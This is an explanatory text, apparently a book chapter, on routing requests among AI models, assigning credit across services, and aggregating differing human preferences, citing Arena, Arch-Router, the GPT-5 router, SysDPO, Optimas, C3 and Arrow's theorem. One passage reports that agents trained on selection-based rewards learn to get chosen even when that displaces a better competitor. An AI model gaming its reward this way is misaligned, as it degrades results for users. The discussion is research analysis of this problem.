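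Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) give the rule in *Meta-Router* for the simplest case, a choice between one premium service and one cheap one. The router uses the premium service only if the expected gain in quality is greater than w, the improvement needed to justify the extra cost. They note that real costs are harder to handle because providers charge by text length, so the router has to estimate how long an answer will be before it is generated.

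Votes cannot determine w, or a and b in the example. If the developers set both charges to zero, the router sends Careful every request where people like its summaries even slightly better, and if they set the charges high enough, it sends every request to Fast. The company that runs the router usually pays for the computing, so it has its own reasons to prefer some settings, and users seldom see which it chose.

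After the user reads the summary, the system records the request, the service it chose and what the user did next. A well-designed router also records how likely it was to choose that service, which matters when developers try to learn from the results.

### Max, a router trained on Arena's votes

Arena trained its own router, Max, on more than 5 million votes and released it in 2026. The basic version took part in blind votes under a code name, like any other model, and came first overall with a score of 1500. It also led in every major category, including coding and mathematics. A version that takes delay into account scored 1495 and began its answers more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model.

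The slower version's five-point lead means that voters can be expected to prefer it to the faster one 50.7 per cent of the time. On these figures, the faster version saves a lot of time with almost no loss of votes, and Arena made it the default for its ordinary chat.

A later version also covers search, images and code. Arena compares it only with the models it could route to when it was last trained, so newer models may now outperform it. Among those models, it came first in every category except two kinds of image editing, where it came second but was much faster than the winner.

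For questions about pictures, Max sent 62 per cent of requests to one version of GPT-5.2, and Arena attributes a 12-point gain to the other 38 per cent. If that gain is relative to using GPT-5.2 for everything, Max should win about 51.7 per cent of votes against it. Votes should split evenly where Max uses GPT-5.2 itself, so Max must win about 54.5 per cent of the rest. That is a real improvement, but most users would struggle to notice it in one conversation.

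Arena tested its own product on its own ranking, using a router trained on votes from the same site. The results show that Max predicts the preferences of Arena's voters well. They are weaker evidence that Max would suit the users of a research assistant, who ask different questions for different reasons. On standard benchmarks, for which Arena had not tuned Max, Arena reports that it performs about as well as the top models, but no better.

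### Letting users write the routing rules

A router can also ask people for their preferences directly. Tran, Paracha and colleagues (2025), in *Arch-Router*, object that routers trained on benchmarks or pooled votes treat quality as one objective quantity, when people differ over tone, style and what a task requires. They add that such routers cope badly with unfamiliar requests and need retraining when a new model arrives. (The second complaint is a little strong. Ong and colleagues found that their routers still worked when they swapped in a different pair of models.)

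With Arch-Router, the user writes a list of policies in plain language, such as "summarising legal documents" or "explaining code", and names a preferred model for each. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters reads the conversation and picks the policy that fits best. The router then looks up the model for that policy in a table. If a request is too vague to match an action such as summarising, the router can fall back on a broad subject such as law. The user can replace a model by changing one line of the table, without retraining anything.

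Tran and colleagues, who work at Katanemo Labs, the company that makes the router, trained it on 43,000 examples that language models had generated. These included conversations that change subject halfway and lists from which the right policy was missing. They then tested it on four public datasets:

| Model | Single turns right | Whole conversations right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arch-Router | 96.05 | 88.48 | 93.17 |
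| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.24 | 87.45 | 92.79 |
| GPT-4o | 93.96 | 84.52 | 89.74 |
| The same small model before training | 34.37 | 11.61 | 20.69 |

Arch-Router scores only 0.38 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet overall, but it is far smaller and so should be cheaper to run. Its claimed 7.71 per cent advantage over "top proprietary LLMs" is an average that includes small, cheap models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

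The test of Arch-Router measures whether the router picked the policy that matched the label, not whether anyone liked the answer. A user who believes a certain model is best for legal summaries will get that model every time, even if another has since become much better. Arch-Router follows stated preferences, so users have to find out for themselves whether their preferences were wise. That may suit a law firm that tests models carefully, but it is hard for a student who has never heard of most of them.

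### The GPT-5 router

ChatGPT's router reached far more people than any of these systems. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 as a combination of a fast model, a slower one that reasons at length before answering, and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the router based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether the task needed tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals including users switching models, how often people preferred each response, and measured correctness.

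These signals complement one another. When a user manually switches to the reasoning model, the router probably chose wrongly, and measuring correctness identifies some answers that people like but should not trust.

The launch nevertheless went badly. OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default for everyone and removed the older models from the menu. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes two groups of unhappy users. Some had grown attached to the manner of GPT-4o, an earlier model, and one wrote that it had helped them through depression. Others had lost a working routine, or suspected that the router sent all their requests to cheaper and weaker models. No router could have satisfied the first group, because OpenAI had withdrawn the model they wanted.

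OpenAI said it had fixed bugs in GPT-5's routing, according to *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025). Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies routing, suspected that the system sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and joined the results, which would allow small contradictions, but he could not confirm this. He compared the difficulty of perfecting a router to that of building Amazon's recommendation system, which took many specialists years.

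Within days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the return of GPT-4o and said ChatGPT would show which model was answering. OpenAI also let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, as The Decoder reported.

The suspicion about cheap models fits the overall figures poorly. Altman said shortly after the launch that the router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent, and the share of paying Plus subscribers from 7 to 24 per cent. On average, people were getting more of the expensive model. But the router could still have given a weaker model to someone who had always picked a reasoning model by hand, and such people were probably more likely than most to notice and complain.

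Four months later OpenAI withdrew the router from free users and from subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 11 December 2025 give the reason as "to maximize choice": these users would now get the fast model unless they selected Thinking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, one unnamed source gave a different explanation to WIRED, which first reported the change. Reasoning models can take minutes to answer, and the source said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day. OpenAI told WIRED that, according to user feedback, these users preferred the standard chat.

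Saving money may also have been a reason for the change. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes it as a cost-saving measure. This is Gizmodo's own interpretation, but it is plausible because free users' use of expensive models rose sevenfold.

If WIRED's source was right, the router failed partly on a measure that OpenAI had not listed among its training signals. A router could get better at predicting which answers people prefer and at finding correct ones, even as fewer people came back the next day.

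OpenAI had also used the router for a purpose largely unrelated to preference, which was to send conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models because they handled them better. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI switched these conversations to an improved version of the fast model in October 2025 because it now handled them just as well and answered sooner.

Paying customers kept automatic switching until 14 September 2026, when OpenAI retired it for the Plus and Pro plans, except for safety. They now choose how long ChatGPT thinks with a slider that runs from Instant to higher levels that depend on their plan. Free and Go users press a Think button. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, typing "think harder" no longer changes the level on Plus and Pro, although a similar phrase was one of the router's cues at launch. OpenAI may still move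 users to another model when they reach a usage limit, and Business customers still have a setting that lets ChatGPT add thinking time by itself.

OpenAI has thus returned most of the routing to ChatGPT's users, who again have to know which questions are hard. This does not mean that routing fails in general. Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the software company Anyscale, told Goldman that a system of several models has lasting advantages because a company can upgrade one part without retraining the rest.

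### Learning only about the service chosen

When ChatGPT's router sent a question to the fast model, OpenAI did not learn what that user would have thought of the slower model's answer. Arena avoids this problem by showing two answers every time, but most products show one. If a router always picks the service that looks best, its mistakes can therefore go undetected.

Suppose that a well-tested summariser pleases 55 per cent of users and that a new one would please 60 per cent. The router tries the new one on ten requests, then keeps whichever has the higher share of likes. There is a 37 per cent chance that the new summariser gets five likes or fewer, in which case the router drops the better service and collects no further ratings that could correct the error. If a bad service does well by chance in its first ten requests, the router keeps using it, and complaints soon reveal the mistake.

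The remedy is *exploration*, which means sometimes choosing a service that does not currently look best in order to learn about it. The simplest method sends a small share of requests, such as 5 per cent, to a service picked at random. If the new summariser gets 500 requests a day this way, one day's likes are enough to estimate its quality to within about 4 percentage points, just enough to detect a 5-point advantage. A more efficient method, *Thompson sampling*, keeps a range of plausible quality values for each service, draws one value at random from each range and chooses the service with the highest draw. A service with few ratings has a wide range, so the method tries it often at first and less often as ratings accumulate.

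Requests that the router assigns at random also allow a fair comparison between services. A good router otherwise sends easy requests to the cheap summariser and hard ones to the expensive summariser. The cheap one may then get likes on 90 per cent of its summaries and the expensive one on 70 per cent, although the expensive one would do better on every request. A developer who compared these figures would drop the better summariser.

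If the router recorded the probability of each choice, developers can also use the other requests by giving more weight to results from unlikely choices. A result from a choice that had a 5 per cent probability counts 20 times. These estimates are correct on average but unstable, because a few heavily weighted results can change them a lot. They also cannot assess a choice that the router would never have made.

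Exploration gives some users worse answers for the benefit of others. This hardly matters when someone wants a summary of a press release, but it is harder to defend when someone asks about the dose of a medicine. For such requests, developers can run the second service in the background and pay experts to compare the answers, so that no user receives an experimental one. Each comparison costs more, but this method avoids relying on what users happen to like.

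### When voters and experts disagree

More exploration only gives developers a better estimate of what users prefer. Zhang and colleagues point out that in fields such as medicine and programming, users' votes can differ systematically from expert judgement. Expert judgements are scarce because someone qualified has to inspect each answer. HealthBench, a test built on criteria written by physicians, has only 5,000 conversations.

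Zhang and colleagues compare a premium model with a cheap one, on a scale where positive numbers favour the premium model. For a request q, let m(q) be the average gain in quality that experts would find and η(q) the average gain according to voters. The bias is the difference:

Δ(q) = m(q) − η(q)

Suppose voters slightly prefer the cheap model's simple answers to questions about drug doses, so the average vote is −0.1, while experts put the premium model ahead by 0.3. The bias is then 0.4. If the premium model must be better by at least 0.2 to justify its extra cost, a router trained on votes sends these questions to the cheap model, while one trained on expert judgements sends them to the premium model.

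Pooling both kinds of data does not solve the problem. With 5,000 expert judgements and 95,000 votes on such questions, the pooled average is −0.08, and more votes would only bring it closer to −0.1.

Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the bias for each kind of request, add it to the votes, and train the router on the corrected votes and the expert judgements together. They estimate the bias with methods from medical statistics, treating expert evaluation as a treatment that some requests received and others did not, and estimating how much it changes the result for each kind of request. The correction can therefore be large for questions about drug doses and near zero for holiday plans.

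In their numerical experiments, this gave more accurate routing and a better balance of quality against cost. But if experts have judged no questions on a subject, such as drug doses, the method can only estimate the bias from other subjects. The expert scores and the votes must also be on comparable scales, and Zhang and colleagues found that rescaling the scores to match the votes could improve the results substantially.

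### The inflated winner

When a developer picks the service with the highest measured score, that score tends to overstate the service's quality, even if the measurements are unbiased. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. Suppose a developer tests 20 summarisers that are equally good, and each measured score has random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score will usually be too high by luck, on average by about 0.19. With two summarisers the average excess would be about 0.06, and with 100 it would be about 0.25.

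The highest-scoring service is still the best guess, so the developer has not necessarily made a bad choice. But the service will not perform as well as its score suggests. To correct for this, the developer can test it again on new requests and rely only on the second score.

For every request, a router compares predicted win rates, which contain errors, and picks the service with the highest one, so the services it picks will tend to do worse than predicted. Adding more services widens this gap unless the predictions also improve. Developers should therefore judge a router by the votes its answers receive rather than by the win rates it predicted.

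### Gaming and fragility

Customers and journalists read Arena's ranking, which gives companies a reason to test many versions of a model and publish only the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Arena had let a few large companies do this in private. Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high through luck alone. Singh and colleagues also submitted identical copies of one model and got different scores, with other models ranked between them.

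"The Leaderboard Illusion" argues that large companies also gained from Arena's data, since their models took part in more votes, which gave the companies more of the requests that visitors make. In one experiment, training a model largely on Arena data more than doubled its win rate on a test made from similar requests. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

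Arena disputed several of their figures and objected that a language model, not human voters, had judged the answers in that experiment. It also said that any company may submit models, so a company that submits fewer is not treated unfairly. This is only a partial answer, because small companies cannot afford 27 versions and readers of the ranking could not see how many attempts a company had made to get its score.

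If Arena scores the released model only on new votes, the benefit of luck disappears. Private testing still helps the company, because the 27 versions presumably differed in how much they pleased Arena's visitors, and the company can choose the one that pleases them most.

Llama 4 Maverick shows how large this effect can be. In April 2025 Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put the model in second place. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version developers could download. When Arena tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd. Arena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. A developer who chose Maverick for the research assistant because of its ranking would have installed a different version from the one those voters had rated.

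Voters can cheat too. The ranking relies on voters not knowing which model wrote which answer, but models answer in recognisable ways. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used simulations based on past votes to show that hundreds of dishonest votes could raise a model's rank. Sites can make this harder by limiting how often a person votes and looking for unusual voting patterns, although strict checks also put off honest visitors.

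A few votes can determine which model ranks first, even when everyone is honest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Jenny Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a fast way to find the votes that most affect a result. In one set of more than 57,000 Arena votes, removing two changed which model came first. Those two votes had the most influence on the result, and removing two at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. Two votes could change the leader only because the top models were nearly tied.

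Those two votes matter a great deal to a company that wants to advertise the best model in the world, but much less to the developers of the research assistant. The developers lose almost nothing by choosing the second-ranked of two nearly equal models, and it may be cheaper.

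## Tracing one judgement back through several services

A vote between two summarisers shows which summary the voter liked better. A rating of the research assistant's final report is harder to use, because the search service, the summariser and the fact-checker all contributed to the report. Nobody rated the documents, the draft or the flags that passed between these services. *Credit assignment* means working out which component of a system caused a good or bad result.

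Collecting more ratings of the final report does not by itself show which services matter. Suppose a router always uses the first of two equally good summarisers. Users would give the same share of likes if it always used the second, so the likes cannot show which summariser matters. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves a general version of this point. Developers therefore need records that link each rating to what each service produced.

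With such records, developers can give every service the whole rating, which *Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System* (2026) describes as common practice. A good search service then gets a thumbs-down whenever the summariser misreads a figure. Over many ratings these errors average out, so training still moves each service in the right direction, but slowly, because each service's feedback also varies with how the others perform. Ben-Gal and Tong compared this shared reward with a signal that subtracts what the system would have earned without the agent being trained. In one measurement, that signal had 41 per cent of the shared reward's noise in a team of three agents, and 9 per cent in a team of nine.

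### Rating each service separately

Developers can avoid the problem by collecting comparisons for each service separately, as they did to train the summariser. For the search service, raters would compare two lists of documents. But the raters don't see what the other services will do with the output, so they may prefer output that makes the final report worse.

Suppose the developers test two search services on 100 questions about schools. Plain returns official evaluations, and Vivid returns news stories about striking cases. Raters who see only the lists prefer Vivid's on 70 of the questions. Plain's documents contain the correct figure for 90 questions, and Vivid's for 60. If the summariser copies figures correctly nine times out of ten, the results are:

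| | Plain | Vivid |
|---|---|---|
| Lists that raters prefer | 30 | 70 |
| Questions for which the documents have the correct figure | 90 | 60 |
| Final reports with the correct figure | 81 | 54 |

Choosing the search service with the highest ratings for its own results reduces the number of accurate reports by a third. The other services' ratings don't reveal this drop. Lively stories may make the summaries more pleasant to read, and the fact-checker compares the report with the documents, so it passes a wrong figure if a news story contains the same error.

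The developers could ask raters which list would lead to a better report, but this is hard to predict. In *Optimas*, Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, a general language model, 20 examples and asked it to score intermediate outputs from five AI systems. Its scores picked the output with the better expected final result 49.5 per cent of the time, no better than a coin toss. People who know a system well might do better, but the study did not test them.

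A similar error can occur in a system with a router if developers credit only the service whose answer the user received. Ben-Gal and Tong give an example in which a router uses agent 1's answer 80 per cent of the time and agent 2's otherwise. When both answers are correct, agent 1 receives an average reward of 0.8, even though removing it would change nothing. When only agent 2 is correct, agent 1 receives zero, even though it lowers the expected result by 0.8. Training on this reward teaches an agent to get selected, even at the expense of a better competitor. In exact calculations for eight small systems, this training always ended with worse results than training on the shared reward. In their experiments with language models, however, the bias was too small to measure reliably.

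### Changing one service and comparing the reports

Developers can instead judge a service by its effect on the final report. They replace the summariser, keep everything else the same, and compare users' ratings of the reports before and after the change.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, apply this idea to single messages. Their method, C3, records everything that each agent reads and writes. It then returns to one point in the record, generates several alternatives to the message written there, and lets the later agents finish the task several times from each. The credit for a message is

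credit = average final result after this message − average final result after the alternatives

If users would approve three of the four reports that follow summary A, two of the four that follow B and one of the four that follow C, then A's credit is 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375. B's credit is zero and C's is −0.375.

Deleting a message instead of replacing it can give misleading results. A fact-checker that receives an empty message may behave in ways it never would in normal use. Chen and colleagues prove that repeating the test does not remove this error.

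C3 was tested on teams that solved mathematics problems. With four continuations for each alternative, its ranking of the messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 continuations. Two rankings that each used 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73, so there was little room for improvement. A model trained to predict the value of each message from the same data reached only 0.29. Training a two-agent team with C3 raised its score on a mathematics test by 8.28 points more than the better of two rival methods did.

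A program graded the mathematics. If people had to grade the research assistant's reports, they would judge 16 for a single message, with four continuations for each of four alternatives. Covering all three services would take 48 judgements per question. A reward model could replace most of these judgements, but the developers would risk overoptimising its score.

Testing one change at a time can also miss the best system altogether. Suppose that users approve the following shares of reports:

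| | Old summariser | New summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Old search | 60% | 50% |
| New search | 50% | 90% |

The new search service might return tables of data where the old one returned prose. The old summariser misreads tables, and the new summariser, built for tables, summarises prose badly. A developer who replaces either service alone sees approval fall by 10 points and reverses the change. The developer therefore never tests both new services together, the combination with 90 per cent approval, and more ratings of the two failed changes would only make the developer more confident in rejecting them.

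In this example, the value of the new search service depends on which summariser it works with. It loses 10 points with the old summariser and adds 40 with the new one. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, averages a component's contribution over every order in which the components could be added. Here it gives each new service (−10 + 40)/2 = 15 points, which together equal the actual gain of 30. But the developer can calculate this only after testing the two new services together.

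The number of ratings needed to test every combination grows quickly. Distinguishing 60 per cent approval from 50 per cent takes about 190 ratings per version, so the four combinations above need about 760. Ten services with one possible replacement each have 1,024 combinations, which would need about 195,000 ratings. Testing only single changes and pairs would take about 10,600 ratings and would find the 90 per cent system, but would miss any improvement that requires three changes at once.

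### Training every service on the same comparison

*Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents SysDPO, a method that trains all the services together on comparisons of the final result. SysDPO extends direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

The method starts with a diagram of which service passes work to which, with no loops. For a request x, suppose one model writes a draft y with probability p(y|x), and another turns it into a report z with probability q(z|x,y). The probability of the whole run is the product of the two:

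P(y,z|x) = p(y|x) × q(z|x,y)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the score that direct preference optimisation gives to the run splits into one term for each model:

score = β ln[p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)] + β ln[q(z|x,y) / q₀(z|x,y)]

Here p₀ and q₀ are the probabilities before training, and β controls how far the models can move from them. For each comparison, training reduces

loss = −ln σ(score of preferred run − score of rejected run)

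This makes both the draft and the final report from the preferred run more likely relative to those from the rejected run. One comparison therefore trains both models, even though they exchange ordinary text.

SysDPO does not identify which model was responsible for a particular result. It gives both terms the same weight in each comparison, so if a user prefers a report despite its poor draft, training also favours the poor draft. Other comparisons have to correct this.

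The version above, SysDPO-Direct, needs a record of the drafts. Most existing datasets contain only requests and final answers, so Wang and colleagues also developed SysDPO-Sampling. It generates a few likely and varied drafts and estimates the probability of a final answer by adding up the ways to reach it through them:

P(z|x) ≈ Σ p(y|x) × q(z|x,y), summed over the sampled drafts

In their tests, two drafts worked as well as four.

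One test of SysDPO-Direct used a system in which a language model wrote three captions and an image generator drew a picture for each. The pictures had to show a steady change, such as a scene becoming brighter. A program scored the pictures to determine which sequence was better.

| Training | Sequences in the correct order |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Image generator only | 38% |
| Language model only | 65% |
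| Both | 73% |

Generating four sequences and picking the highest-scoring one, with no training, gave 67 per cent. Joint training did better, but selection alone achieved part of the gain.

SysDPO-Sampling was tested on a pair of small language models, one of which improved the other's answer. GPT-4 Turbo compared the results with the preferred answers in a public dataset. With instructions alone, the pair won 12.8 per cent of comparisons, rising to 16.6 per cent after separate training and 19.8 per cent after joint training. The test had only 193 requests, so the gap between separate and joint training is about six requests and could be due to chance. Against the untrained pair, the jointly trained pair won 66.4 per cent of comparisons and the separately trained pair won 57.3 per cent, a larger gap.

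Wang and colleagues also prove that SysDPO-Direct can match people's preferences exactly, but only under ideal conditions, which include unlimited comparisons and training data in which every combination of intermediate and final outputs can occur. Data from the old search service and the old summariser would contain few, if any, tables followed by good summaries. Joint training can reach the 90 per cent system only if a person or random variation produces such examples.

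### Local scores that track the final result

Optimas gives each component its own reward model, which Wu and colleagues call a local reward function. Its score should predict how much an output will help the whole system. For component k with input x_k and two possible outputs y⁺ and y⁻, they require that

if r_k(x_k, y⁺) ≥ r_k(x_k, y⁻), then E[R | y⁺] ≥ E[R | y⁻]

where r_k is the local score, R is the score of the final result, and E means the average over runs of the later components. A list of documents should thus get a higher local score only if it leads to reports that are at least as good on average.

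To train the summariser's local score, Optimas would run the research assistant up to the summariser and generate two summaries. It would then finish the report several times from each summary by running the fact-checker, and average the results. The summary with the better average counts as preferred, even if a rater who saw only the two summaries would choose the other. Optimas fits the local score to many such pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

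Optimas then picks a component at random and improves it against its local score. Depending on the component, this can mean rewriting a prompt, retraining a model, choosing a different model or changing a setting. Optimas keeps the change only if the whole system does better on a small set of test requests. After each successful change, it also collects a few new pairs and updates the local scores, because a new summariser, for example, can change which documents are useful.

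Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems, comparing it with other automatic methods for improving them:

| Task | Components | Before | Best other method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 3 | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 4 | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search | 3 | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Questions that need several documents | 5 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
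| Writing code | 3 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

Optimas was the only method that improved results on all five tasks. Wu and colleagues report an average gain of 11.92 per cent over the best alternative, but for two tasks they did not use the highest alternative score. Correcting this lowers the average gain to about 10.6 per cent. Some gains are also small in absolute terms. The recommendation test had 99 cases, so the rise from 21.2 to 24.2 per cent means about three more correct answers.

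The local scores picked the output with the better expected final result 78 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o had done no better than chance. They also reproduced the quirks of the final measure. In the system that answered questions using several documents, one component's local score favoured short outputs because the measure of the final answer also favoured them. If users of the research assistant liked confident reports regardless of accuracy, the local scores for every service would reflect that preference.

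Optimas needed between about 210 and 2,020 runs of the whole system for each task, and 710 on average. The recommendation system used about 120 runs to first train the local scores, 100 to update them and 93 to check changes. Existing answer keys and tests scored all the results. If people judged the result of each run instead, many companies could afford the hundreds or few thousand judgements needed.

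Optimas can still get stuck at 60 per cent in the example of the two new services. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Optimas reaches a system that can't be improved by changing only one component. The old search service with the old summariser is already a system like that. The search service's local score would also steer it away from tables, because the old summariser handles them badly.

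### When local approval adds up

Picking the best-rated version of each service produces the best system if two conditions hold. The best-rated version must be the one that leads to the best final results, and it must remain the best whichever versions of the other services it works with. Developers can then switch the services to their best-rated versions one at a time, without any switch making the final result worse.

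Vivid's ratings fail this test because they favour the search service that leads to worse reports. The new search service fails it even if its ratings are perfect, because whether it helps depends on the summariser. The condition Optimas enforces covers only the current versions of the other components, so it cannot guarantee that two separate improvements will work together.

Predicting the size of a combined gain requires more. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that each component can have one fixed value, with the values adding up for every group, only if the components never interact. For the research assistant, this means

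approval(both new) − approval(new summariser only) = approval(new search only) − approval(both old)

In the example, the left side is 40 points and the right side is −10.

Services interact at handovers because one service's output is another's input. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 and the image generator DALL·E for three pictures of a cat becoming angrier. In one attempt, GPT-4 described a calm cat, a slightly irritated cat and a very angry cat. DALL·E drew each one accurately, but the pictures together did not show a clear progression. A rater who checked each caption and picture separately could have approved all six.

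Services that share context can affect one another even without a direct handover. If the search service adds 50 pages to a record that every service reads, the fact-checker may overlook a correction on page 40. Adding fewer pages might have looked worse to the search service's raters but led to a more accurate report. Training one service can also change others that run on the same underlying model.

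Interactions are sometimes small. In Wang and colleagues' image system, training the image generator alone added 6 points and training the language model alone added 33. Training both added 41, slightly more than the sum. In the pair of language models, the separate gains were 3.2 and 5.3 points and the joint gain was 7.0, less than their sum. In both systems, training either model alone helped, unlike in the example where each change looks harmful on its own.

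### Small teams and separate owners

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, trained pairs of agents on comparisons of their joint work. In the coding task, for example, one agent wrote helper functions and the other wrote the main program. The researchers compared these teams with untrained teams and with single models of similar total size:

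| Task | Best untrained team | Best team trained on comparisons | Best trained single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (quality score) | 22.9 | 92.9 | 94.5 |
| Coding (tests passed) | 62.5 | 65.8 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools (correct calls) | 25.5 | 48.3 | 56.3 |
| Travel plans (basic constraints met) | 66.9 | 76.4 | 75.6 |

Training on comparisons helped the teams in every task, and greatly in two of them. But a single trained model did about as well or better, so these results are a weak reason to split a task between two services when one could do it.

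The timing of the comparisons also mattered. Liu and colleagues collected 80 comparisons either all at once, before training, or in four rounds of 20 as the agents improved. With a reward model, agents that could not see each other's work passed 46.4 per cent of the coding tests after the single collection and 59.7 per cent after the four rounds. With a version of direct preference optimisation, the figures were 23.0 and 58.5 per cent. For travel plans, however, this second method did slightly better with the single collection.

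Comparisons with a better-informed system could do harm. Agents that saw only their own part of the task learned from comparisons with a model that saw everything, and their coding scores fell to about 20 per cent or less. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to behaviour that the agents could not reproduce without the missing information. A summariser might have the same problem if its developers compared it with one that could read the search service's private notes.

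Estimating each agent's contribution becomes more useful as teams grow. In Ben-Gal and Tong's experiments on school mathematics, with three agents it gave no advantage over a shared reward, but with nine it did better in 24 of 30 comparisons. However, the nine agents worked separately on the same problem and a router picked one answer at random, so the experiment involved no handovers.

Research on larger teams is still sparse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, includes 69 papers, six of them about several agents. Another survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), finds the least work on credit for individual messages and for the orchestrator, the component that decides which agents to start. The research assistant's router has a similar role. If it skips the fact-checker to save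 time, a poor report may be the fault of that decision rather than of any service that wrote the report.

In the training experiments described here, the judgements came from programs, answer keys, language models or existing datasets, not from people comparing the final outputs of the system in training. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well these methods would work when users disagree, make mistakes or change their minds.

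These methods are also harder to use when the services have different owners. SysDPO needs the probability of each output and permission to retrain the models, and a company that rents out a search service may provide neither. C3 needs a complete record of whatever affects the later steps. Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee that the credit is correct if the search company changes its index between two runs, or if its service relies on a memory that the developers cannot see.

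Optimas comes closer to this situation. It can improve a rented model by changing the prompt or choosing another model, and its system for medical questions chose among models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But one team of researchers controlled every prompt and could run the whole system at any time. In a real market, the search company and the summariser's supplier might refuse to share their records, and each would have its own customers to please. If the assistant's developers paid suppliers each time the router selected them, a supplier could earn more by getting requests that would otherwise have gone to a better competitor, even if the final reports got worse.

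## Combining the judgements of many people

A rating is still only one person's opinion, even after developers have traced it to the summariser. Suppose the research assistant can write two summaries of the evidence on four-day school weeks. Most teachers prefer the one with effect sizes and margins of error, and most parents prefer the one in plain words. A reward model gives each summary a single score, so unless the scores are equal, the summary that one group prefers will score lower.

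An *aggregation rule* turns many people's differing judgements into one ranking, score or choice. Anyone who fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons is using such a rule, even if nobody chose it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary reward modelling treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. That suits a question such as whether a summary misquotes a document, where a dissenting rater has probably made a mistake, but it doesn't suit the disagreement between the teachers and the parents, because neither group is mistaken. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that conflicts of this kind arise throughout development, over data, labels and training objectives, and that a few developers usually settle them without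 treating them as collective decisions.

### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, deals with such conflicts. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options, which could be three summarisers:

| Number of people | First choice | Second | Third |
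|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Summariser A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. This is a *Condorcet cycle*. Each person's ranking is consistent, but whichever summariser the developers install, a majority would prefer another.

Three well-known rules resolve this cycle, each with a different winner. The *Borda count* gives a summariser two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. *Instant runoff* removes the summariser with the fewest first places, which is C, and transfers each of its votes to that voter's second choice. A then beats B by 12 to 11. *Ranked pairs* discards the narrowest majority, A's over B, which leaves B in first place.

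In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule of this kind can have every property one might want. His theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. It sets four conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings people submit.
- The collective ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
- If everyone ranks X above Y, the collective ranking does too.
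- Whether X comes above Y depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of Z.

The only rules that meet all four are dictatorships, in which one particular person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow's theorem does not apply to every choice. With only two options, majority voting meets all the conditions. Cycles also disappear if people's preferences have a suitable shape, such as the *single-peaked* preferences discussed in Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation*. People would have such preferences about summaries if each had an ideal length and liked a summary less the further it was from that length. The median ideal length would then beat any other in a majority vote. The theorem also does not cover ratings that measure each person's benefit on a common scale, but preference comparisons provide no such scale. Conitzer and colleagues explain that, in the remaining cases,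 avoiding dictatorship and similar rules means relaxing the last condition.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Ordinary reward models violate that last condition. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people with differing aims compare options, a reward model fitted to their comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks the options by Borda count, which here means an option's average chance of winning a comparison with another option. The result covers any *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, such as whether a rater is a teacher or a parent.

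Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best-fitting scores, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one:

average over z of P(y preferred to z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

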